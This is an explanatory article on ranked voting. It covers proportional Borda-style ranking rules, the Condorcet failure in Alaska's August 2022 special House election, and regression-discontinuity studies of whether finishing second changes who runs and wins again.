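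Suppose 60% of voters rank the candidates a, b, c, d, e and 40% rank them d, e, a, c, b. Five candidates form ten pairs, so the first group starts with 6 units and the second with 4.

| Place | Candidate | Weighted Borda score | Price | Paid by the 60% and the 40% | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 6 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 32 | 4 | 3 and 1 | 3 and 3 |
| 2 | d | 3 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 12 | 3 | 0.75 and 2.25 | 2.25 and 0.75 |
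| 3 | b | 2.25 × 2 = 4.5 | 2 | 2 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| 4 | e | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 | 1 | 0 and 0.75 | 0.25 and 0 |

Candidate c comes last, so the final ranking is a, d, b, e, c. It agrees with the larger camp on seven pairs and with the smaller camp on six, more than the six and four pairs to which they are respectively entitled.

The guarantee holds because voters with the same ranking never pay more in total for a placement than the number of pairs on which it agrees with them, and because at most 0.75 of a unit is left over at the end. A camp entitled to six pairs starts with at least six units, so it must spend more than five. The result therefore agrees with the camp on more than five pairs, which means at least six.

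The axiom guarantees little in a large electorate, because it protects only voters with identical rankings. If 1,000 people submit 1,000 different rankings of ten candidates, each is entitled to 0.045 of a pair, which rounds down to zero. The Proportional Sequential Borda rule guarantees less to groups whose rankings differ. Members of a group with a share α of the voters agree with the result, on average, on at least about α/4 of all pairs. Lederer also defines a stronger axiom for such groups, which requires that at least a fraction α of the pairs in the result, rounded down, match the ranking of some member. The Proportional Sequential Borda rule can violate this axiom, but the Flow-adjusting Borda rule, a variant with a more elaborate payment scheme, always satisfies it.

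### Places or pairs?

Proportional places nearly guarantee proportional pairs. According to a bound that Aziz and colleagues prove, if a fraction α of the voters submit the same ranking, any result that is Droop-proportional at every length agrees with them on at least

(αm² − m)/2

pairs. For 40% of the voters and ten candidates, this is 15 of the 45 pairs, compared with a proportional share of 18.

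A ranking that agrees with each camp on a proportional share of pairs guarantees much less about the places each camp's candidates get. In the 60–40 example, the order B1, A1, A2, B2, A3, B3 agrees with the larger camp on 11 of the 15 pairs and with the smaller camp on ten. Both camps get more than Lederer's axiom requires, yet a party that used this order and won one seat would give it to B1, the smaller camp's favourite. A party should therefore want a ranking that shares out places proportionally.

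A group that wants to keep its compromise candidates near the top has a reason to prefer a rule based on pairs of candidates. On the hundred ballots, the Proportional Sequential Borda rule gives C, T, B, with C first instead of last. If there are two seats and T's and B's supporters each want their own representative, ranking C first does little for them. But if the group needs one person whom both camps can accept, ranking C last is a serious mistake.

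## What does a losing candidate learn from a full ranking, and does it affect who runs again?

C's place in the ranking can also influence what C does next. On the hundred ballots for T, C and B, C has the fewest first places but beats both rivals in pairwise votes. Plurality and instant runoff rank the candidates T, B, C, which might persuade C that another campaign would be a waste of money. The Kemeny ranking is C, T, B, which might persuade C that most voters would welcome another campaign. B would also draw opposite conclusions from the two rankings, because B is second in the first and last in the Kemeny ranking.

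Which conclusion is right depends on who else runs. If nobody changes their mind and the next election also uses instant runoff, the results will be:

| Candidates who run | Winner |
|---|---|
| T, C and B | T |
| T and C | C, by 60 to 40 |
| C and B | C, by 66 to 34 |
| T and B | T, by 53 to 47 |

C loses again if the same two rivals run, but wins if either stays out. B never wins, despite finishing second. A candidate deciding whether to run needs the information in this table, which neither ranking contains.

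### What no ranking reveals

A ranking such as T, B, C or C, T, B doesn't show how close each candidate came to winning. If five of B's 34 supporters had put C first, B would have been eliminated before C, and C would have won the instant runoff. If instead four of the 13 voters who rank the candidates C, T, B had preferred B to T, B would have won the final round by 51 to 49.

A ranking of three candidates also cannot show how a fourth would do. Each voter could rank a newcomer in any of four positions, and a newcomer who resembled C could take some of C's few first places.

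Opinions also change between elections. By the next one, the winner has a record to defend and the losers may be better known. The old ballots show only what voters thought of these candidates after one campaign.

Even so, the ballots are more useful to a loser than any ranking made from them, because they at least show who would have won, and by how much, with any smaller set of candidates. Alaska publishes its ballots without the voters' names, and one of its elections turned out almost exactly like the hundred ballots.

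### Alaska in August 2022

Alaska's only seat in the US House of Representatives fell vacant when Don Young died in 2022. About 190,000 people voted in the special election on August 16, the first in the state to use instant runoff, according to *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026). Mary Peltola, a Democrat, ran against two Republicans, Nick Begich and the former governor Sarah Palin.

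Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, compiled the ballots:

| First choice | Second choice Peltola | Second choice Palin | Second choice Begich | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | – | 4,645 | 47,407 | 23,747 | 75,799 |
| Palin | 3,652 | – | 34,049 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Begich | 15,467 | 27,053 | – | 11,290 | 53,810 |

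Peltola had 40% of the first choices, Palin 31% and Begich 29%. Begich went out first, and Peltola beat Palin in the final round by 91,266 to 86,026. But Begich was the Condorcet winner:

- Begich beats Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451
- Begich beats Palin by 101,217 to 63,618

The elimination order is therefore Peltola, Palin, Begich, and the pairwise order is Begich, Peltola, Palin. Peltola corresponds to T, Palin to B and Begich to C. It is very unusual for the Condorcet winner, here Begich, to lose an instant runoff. Graham-Squire and McCune knew of only one other American case, the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont.

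Begich led Peltola by 8,408 votes in the pairwise count, but more than twice that many people, 21,272, voted only for Palin and expressed no preference between the other two. Since Begich and Palin belonged to the same party, these voters might well have increased his lead if they had ranked everyone, but the ballots can't confirm this.

Both losers came close to winning. If 2,582 of Palin's supporters, or 1.4% of all voters, had moved Begich from second place to first, Palin would have been eliminated before him and he would have won. Palin would have beaten Peltola if 2,621 of the Begich voters who ranked Peltola second had ranked Palin second instead. Although Palin lost every pairwise comparison, she was about as close to winning as Begich, the Condorcet winner.

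Extra support doesn't always help a candidate under instant runoff, which makes the totals even harder to interpret. Graham-Squire and McCune imagine that 6,000 of the people who voted only for Palin had ranked Peltola first and Palin second. That change would have eliminated Palin first and turned Peltola's win into a loss to Begich, by 87,859 votes to 85,451.

A loser's prospects also depend on the voting method. Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, used the same ballots to estimate the results under two other methods. Peltola would probably still have won under approval voting, but Begich would almost certainly have won under STAR voting, in which voters score the candidates and the two with the highest scores go to a majority runoff.

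### Begich runs again

The same three candidates ran again in November 2022, along with a Libertarian. Judging by the August ballots, Begich's best hope had been for Peltola or Palin to drop out, but neither did. Peltola, now the incumbent, beat Palin in the final round by about 55% to 45%, and Begich finished third again.

Palin did not run for the seat in 2024, but another Republican, Lieutenant Governor Nancy Dahlstrom, ran with Donald Trump's endorsement. In Alaska's primary, each voter picks one candidate and the top four go on to the general election. The Center Square's *Dahlstrom drops out of congressional race* (2024) gives the unofficial results of the August primary as 50.36% for Peltola, 26.95% for Begich and 19.96% for Dahlstrom. Dahlstrom withdrew three days after the vote. Even a low place in the order turned out to be useful, because the fifth-placed candidate then took her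 place on the November ballot, according to ABC News' *Race for Alaska's lone US House seat narrows to final candidates*.

Begich then beat Peltola in November by about 51% to 49%. This fits the August 2022 ballots, on which 52.5% of the voters who expressed a preference between the two preferred Begich. But it is weak confirmation, because more than two years had passed, Peltola had a record in office, and many more people vote in a presidential election.

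The candidates' own statements support a simpler explanation than the idea that Begich ran again and Dahlstrom withdrew because the ballots had shown he could beat Peltola. Dahlstrom said she wanted to see Peltola defeated and that withdrawing was the best way for her to help. The Juneau Empire (2024) connected her decision with Republican fears of repeating 2022. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump-backed Nancy Dahlstrom withdraws from Alaska House race*, Begich had promised to withdraw if he finished behind Dahlstrom, though she had not promised the same. He was therefore willing to let the order of votes in the primary decide which Republican should continue, even though the same kind of order had put him behind Palin when he was the stronger candidate against Peltola.

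The primary could not show which of the two Republicans would do better against Peltola. It is also uncertain whether Dahlstrom's withdrawal changed the result, because her supporters could have ranked Begich second if she had stayed. But in August 2022, only 58% of Palin's supporters ranked Begich second, and only half of Begich's ranked Palin second. A party that expects to lose so many votes when one of its candidates is eliminated has a good reason to want only one on the ballot.

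Similarly, Matt Schultz, a Democrat, suspended his campaign in July 2026 and asked voters to help the independent Bill Hill defeat Begich (Rosen, 2026, *Democrat throws support to independent running for Alaska’s U.S. House seat*). Schultz left before anyone had voted, so he can't have been responding to an order of finish. Another Democrat, Eric Hafner, stayed in the race from a federal prison and got nearly 8% of the vote (Bohrer, 2026, *Republican Nick Begich wins reelection to Alaska's US House seat*).

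Begich beat Hill by 51.35% to 48.65%. Huang (2026), in *Results in Alaska’s 2026 ranked choice voting elections*, reports that 45% of Hafner's ballots passed to Hill and 6% to Begich, so about half went to neither. If the voters behind that half had split between the two in the same proportions, they would have roughly closed the gap. They might not have voted at all without Hafner in the race, but Hill's campaign had reason to worry about him.

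After losing her House seat, Peltola ran for the US Senate and won in November 2026 with just over half of the first-choice votes.

### Comparing candidates who nearly tied

Begich finished behind Palin twice and later won, but a single case can't show whether the order of finish influences who runs again. Simply comparing second-placed and third-placed candidates can't show it either, because those who finish second usually have more support or money and would probably do better next time even if nobody paid attention to their place.

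Regression discontinuity gets around this problem by comparing candidates who barely took a place with candidates who barely missed it. If two candidates get 20.01% and 19.99% of the vote, the weather on election day could account for the difference. Over many such elections, the candidates who barely took the place should therefore resemble those who barely missed it in everything except their place.

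To compare second and third place, let x be a candidate's vote share minus the other's. If they get 22% and 18%, x is 4 for the candidate in second place and −4 for the one in third. Let y be 1 if the candidate runs in the next election and 0 if not. The effect of second place is the jump in the average of y where x crosses zero:

effect = (limit of E[y | x] as x falls to 0) − (limit of E[y | x] as x rises to 0).

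Researchers fit a line to the data on each side of zero, leaving out elections where the gap was large, and measure the distance between the two lines at zero.

### Second place and the next election

Anagol and Fujiwara (2016), in *The Runner-Up Effect*, used this method on plurality elections in Brazil, India and Canada. They chose elections in which second place has no official advantage over third, unlike in a runoff system, where the runner-up gets a longer campaign. They also needed thousands of elections to find enough near-ties, and they left out the United States because it has few serious third candidates.

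The table gives the main estimates from Anagol and Fujiwara's 2014 working paper. The percentages are for candidates who just missed second place, and the effects are how many percentage points second place adds. A candidate counts as running again only if they run for the same office in the same constituency.

| Elections | Races | Ran again | Effect | Won the next election | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
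| Brazilian mayors, 1996–2012 | 10,304 | 30.3% | +9.4 | 9.4% | +8.3 |
| Indian state assemblies, 1951–2013 | 39,214 | 31.9% | +4.4 | 7.8% | +3.4 |
| Indian federal parliament, 1951–2009 | 5,959 | 23.6% | +4.8 | 6.2% | +2.7 |
| Canadian House of Commons, 1867–2011 | 5,948 | 16.8% | +4.6 | 2.4% | −0.2 |

In Brazil, taking second place instead of third nearly doubles a candidate's chance of winning the next election. The effect is smaller in Indian state elections, but that estimate comes from the largest sample. The results for Indian federal elections are less certain, and some analyses show no clear effect. In Canada, second place makes candidates more likely to run again but has no visible effect on winning. So few losing candidates win later elections there that the study could have missed even a large proportional increase.

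Most losing candidates did not run again, whichever place they took. Even among Brazilian candidates who narrowly finished second, only about 40% ran again. Votes seem to matter as well as places, since third-placed candidates who came closer to second were more likely to return than those further behind. This is only a correlation, because candidates with more votes differ in other ways too.

Anagol and Fujiwara checked their design by making the same comparison for the previous election instead of the next one. Candidates who narrowly took second place were no more likely to have run in that election, or to have won it, than those who narrowly missed second place, as we should expect if luck separated them.

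### Does second place help those who run?

Runners-up might win more often only because more of them run. To test this, Anagol and Fujiwara assume that nobody would run again after finishing third but not after finishing second. The effect of second place on the chance of winning, for those who run after taking it, is then

(W − R × q) / S,

where

- W is the effect on winning
- R is the effect on running
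- S is the share of narrow runners-up who run again
- q is the chance that the extra candidates, who run only because they came second, would have won if they had finished third and run anyway.

Nobody can observe q, but reasonable limits on it give a range for the effect. In Brazil, W is 8.3 points, R is 9.4 points and S is 39.7%. If the extra candidates would never have won after finishing third, the effect is 20.9 points. If they would have won as often as the runners-up who did run again, q is 44.8% and the effect is 10.3 points. For the effect to disappear, q would have to be 88%, which is implausible because only 31% of the candidates who narrowly finished third and ran again won.

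The same calculation gives a range of 5.9 to 9.6 points for Indian state elections. The range for Canada includes zero.

### Why would second place help?

Anagol and Fujiwara favor coordination as the explanation. Suppose most voters dislike the winner but split their votes between two other candidates. They would do better next time to unite behind one of the two, and the order of finish makes the runner-up the obvious choice. Several tests support this explanation.

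The most direct evidence comes from individual ballot boxes in Brazil. Voters there keep the same ballot box from one election to the next unless they move far away, and each box holds about 250 votes on average. Anagol and Fujiwara compared 8,738 boxes from 144 elections in which second and third place were within two points of each other. Where the third-placed candidate had received one point more and the winner one point less, the runner-up received about 0.15 points more at the next election. Supporters of the third-placed candidate were also more likely to move to the runner-up than supporters of candidates who had finished lower. These are patterns in groups of voters, since individual votes can't be observed.

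The effects are also larger where uniting would be more useful. In Brazil, finishing second raised a candidate's chance of winning the next election by 9.3 percentage points when the second and third candidates together had more votes than the winner, but by only 3.6 points when they had fewer. The effect on a party's chance of running and winning again was about 7 points when the second and third parties were in the same ideological camp and 4 when they weren't. The differences in India are similar but weaker.

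Another possibility is that people use places as a shortcut. Newspapers might write more about runners-up, parties might refuse to nominate anyone who finished lower than second, or a candidate who came second might feel closer to winning and try harder. There is less evidence for these explanations:

- Canadian newspapers mentioned narrow runners-up no more often than candidates who narrowly finished third.
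- The effect was no larger in Brazilian towns with an AM radio station, or in Indian states with more newspaper readers.
- Indian independents, who need no party's nomination, benefited about as much as other candidates.
- Finishing third instead of fourth had no reliable effect, although a general habit of favouring higher places should apply there too.

These results make it unlikely that a shortcut is the whole explanation, but they don't rule it out, partly because the newspaper test used few candidates. Anagol and Fujiwara also can't tell whether voters coordinate on their own or parties, donors and candidates do it for them.

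Khalil, Oak and Ponnusamy (2024), in *The heterogeneous role of party affiliation in the runner‐up effect*, find that only runners-up without a major party behind them are significantly more likely than third-placed candidates to run again and to win. This may be because voters can already unite around a major party. Anagol and Fujiwara suggested a similar explanation for why the effect was weakest in Canada, where parties are strong.

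### France's second round

In these elections, years pass between one vote and the next. *Coordination and Bandwagon Effects* (Granzier, Pons and Tricaud, 2023) studies French elections, where the second round comes only a week after the first. It measures whether candidates stay in the same election, so it doesn't directly show who would run again years later. But it does show how candidates and voters respond to the order of finish when almost nothing else has had time to change.

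The top two candidates in the first round qualify for the second, and so does anyone else above a certain threshold, which in recent parliamentary elections is 12.5% of registered voters. Any of them may drop out. The sample contains 22,557 races from 26 local and parliamentary elections between 1958 and 2017. The table again shows what happened to candidates who just missed the higher place, and how many percentage points the higher place adds:

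| Places compared | Stayed in | Effect | Won | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 94.1% | +5.6 | 45.8% | +5.8 |
| Second and third | 57.2% | +23.5 | 4.8% | +9.9 |
| Third and fourth | 30.0% | +14.6 | 0.5% | +2.2 |

Granzier and colleagues also find that second place matters most, tripling a candidate's chance of winning. Unlike Anagol and Fujiwara, they find that placing third rather than fourth has an effect too, though it is clearer for staying in the race than for winning.

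Much of this comes from coordination between allies. Placing second instead of third raised a candidate's chance of staying in by 62.7 percentage points when the two belonged to the same political camp, but by only 5.2 when they belonged to different camps. Placing first instead of second also had a larger effect when a third qualified candidate was close behind and so a greater threat to both.

Even when only two candidates qualified, finishing first increased the chance of winning by 5.9 points, which coordination against a third candidate can't explain. Some of this effect comes from agreements between left-wing parties. If both remaining candidates are on the left, the one in second place often withdraws, leaving the other unopposed. The parties argue that their own supporters' first-round votes should decide the seat, rather than the votes of people whose candidates were eliminated.

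Voters also respond to the ranking when neither candidate withdraws. In races with only two qualified candidates, placing first added 1.0 to 1.9 percentage points to the vote share of candidates who stayed in, enough to decide a close race. Granzier and colleagues attribute this mainly to a bandwagon effect, meaning that some people like to vote for a winner.

They also considered whether voters take a higher place as evidence of a better candidate. If so, places should matter less for politicians whom voters already know, but the effects were about as large for incumbents as for others. Press coverage doesn't seem to be responsible either. The researchers searched 76,679 newspaper articles and found that candidates who narrowly took the higher place got no more coverage than those who narrowly missed it. They then read a sample of 517 articles, and fewer than a tenth gave only the candidates'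 places. Of those that reported results, 80% gave the vote shares or the gap between the candidates, or mentioned how close the race had been.

Results for winning are similar in a smaller sample of 4,075 races from 19 other countries. Placing first instead of second adds 7.6 points to the chance of winning, and placing second instead of third adds 15.8, although the 15.8 estimate is imprecise. The effects on staying in the race are smaller and not statistically significant, so voters probably account for more of the difference in those countries than withdrawals do.

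The French results may also help explain why winners run again more often than losers. Galasso, Dano and colleagues find in *Coordination and Incumbency Advantage in Multiparty Systems* that winning a French election raises a candidate's chance of winning the next one by 25.1 percentage points, and that narrow winners are more likely to run again. Winners have the advantage of having held office in the meantime. But Granzier and colleagues find that first place helps even before anyone takes office, so part of the winners' advantage may come from having placed first.

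### Useful information or an arbitrary label?

These studies all look at where candidates placed by vote total. None tests a ranking by pairwise majorities, Borda scores or any other method that uses voters' lower choices. They can't show whether C would run again after finishing first in a Kemeny ranking, or whether voters would pay attention to that ranking.

When two candidates nearly tie, their places give almost no information about their relative strength. A candidate with 20.01% of the vote is about as popular as one with 19.99%, and anyone who looks up the totals can see this. If people treat the two differently, they are responding to the place itself. In races that weren't close, the higher-placed candidate also had clearly more votes, and these studies can't separate the effect of the place from the effect of the votes.

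An arbitrary label can still be useful when a majority would be happy with either of two candidates, because those voters need some way to agree on one, and almost any rule will do. Anagol and Fujiwara roughly estimate how often this matters. If coordination explained the whole effect and voters' preferences stayed the same, the estimate of 8.3 points for Brazil would mean that in about 8% of these close races, the winner would have lost to one of the others in a two-way race. They admit that both assumptions are too strong.

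The runner-up label does harm when it leads people to unite behind the weaker candidate. On the hundred ballots, B is the runner-up, but only C would beat T in a two-way race. Alaskan Republicans were in the same position after August 2022. The order of finish suggested uniting behind Palin, who lost to Peltola by 5,240 votes, but the ballots favoured Begich over Peltola by 8,408. Plurality totals can't reveal this mistake because they don't include second choices.

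The label's use is harder to see when only two candidates remain. Voters who join the bandwagon then aren't helping a divided majority unite, and they may elect a candidate whom most people would otherwise have rejected. Granzier and colleagues conclude that rankings can make elections more representative by helping people coordinate, but less representative through the bandwagon effect.

If labels influence candidates and voters in this way, the order that officials publish matters. Instant runoff made Palin the runner-up in August 2022. Under the Hugo administrators' procedure, officials would have removed Peltola from every ballot and counted again, and Begich would have taken second place, beating Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. Republicans looking for one candidate to support in November would then have seen Begich, the one who could win, listed as the runner-up.
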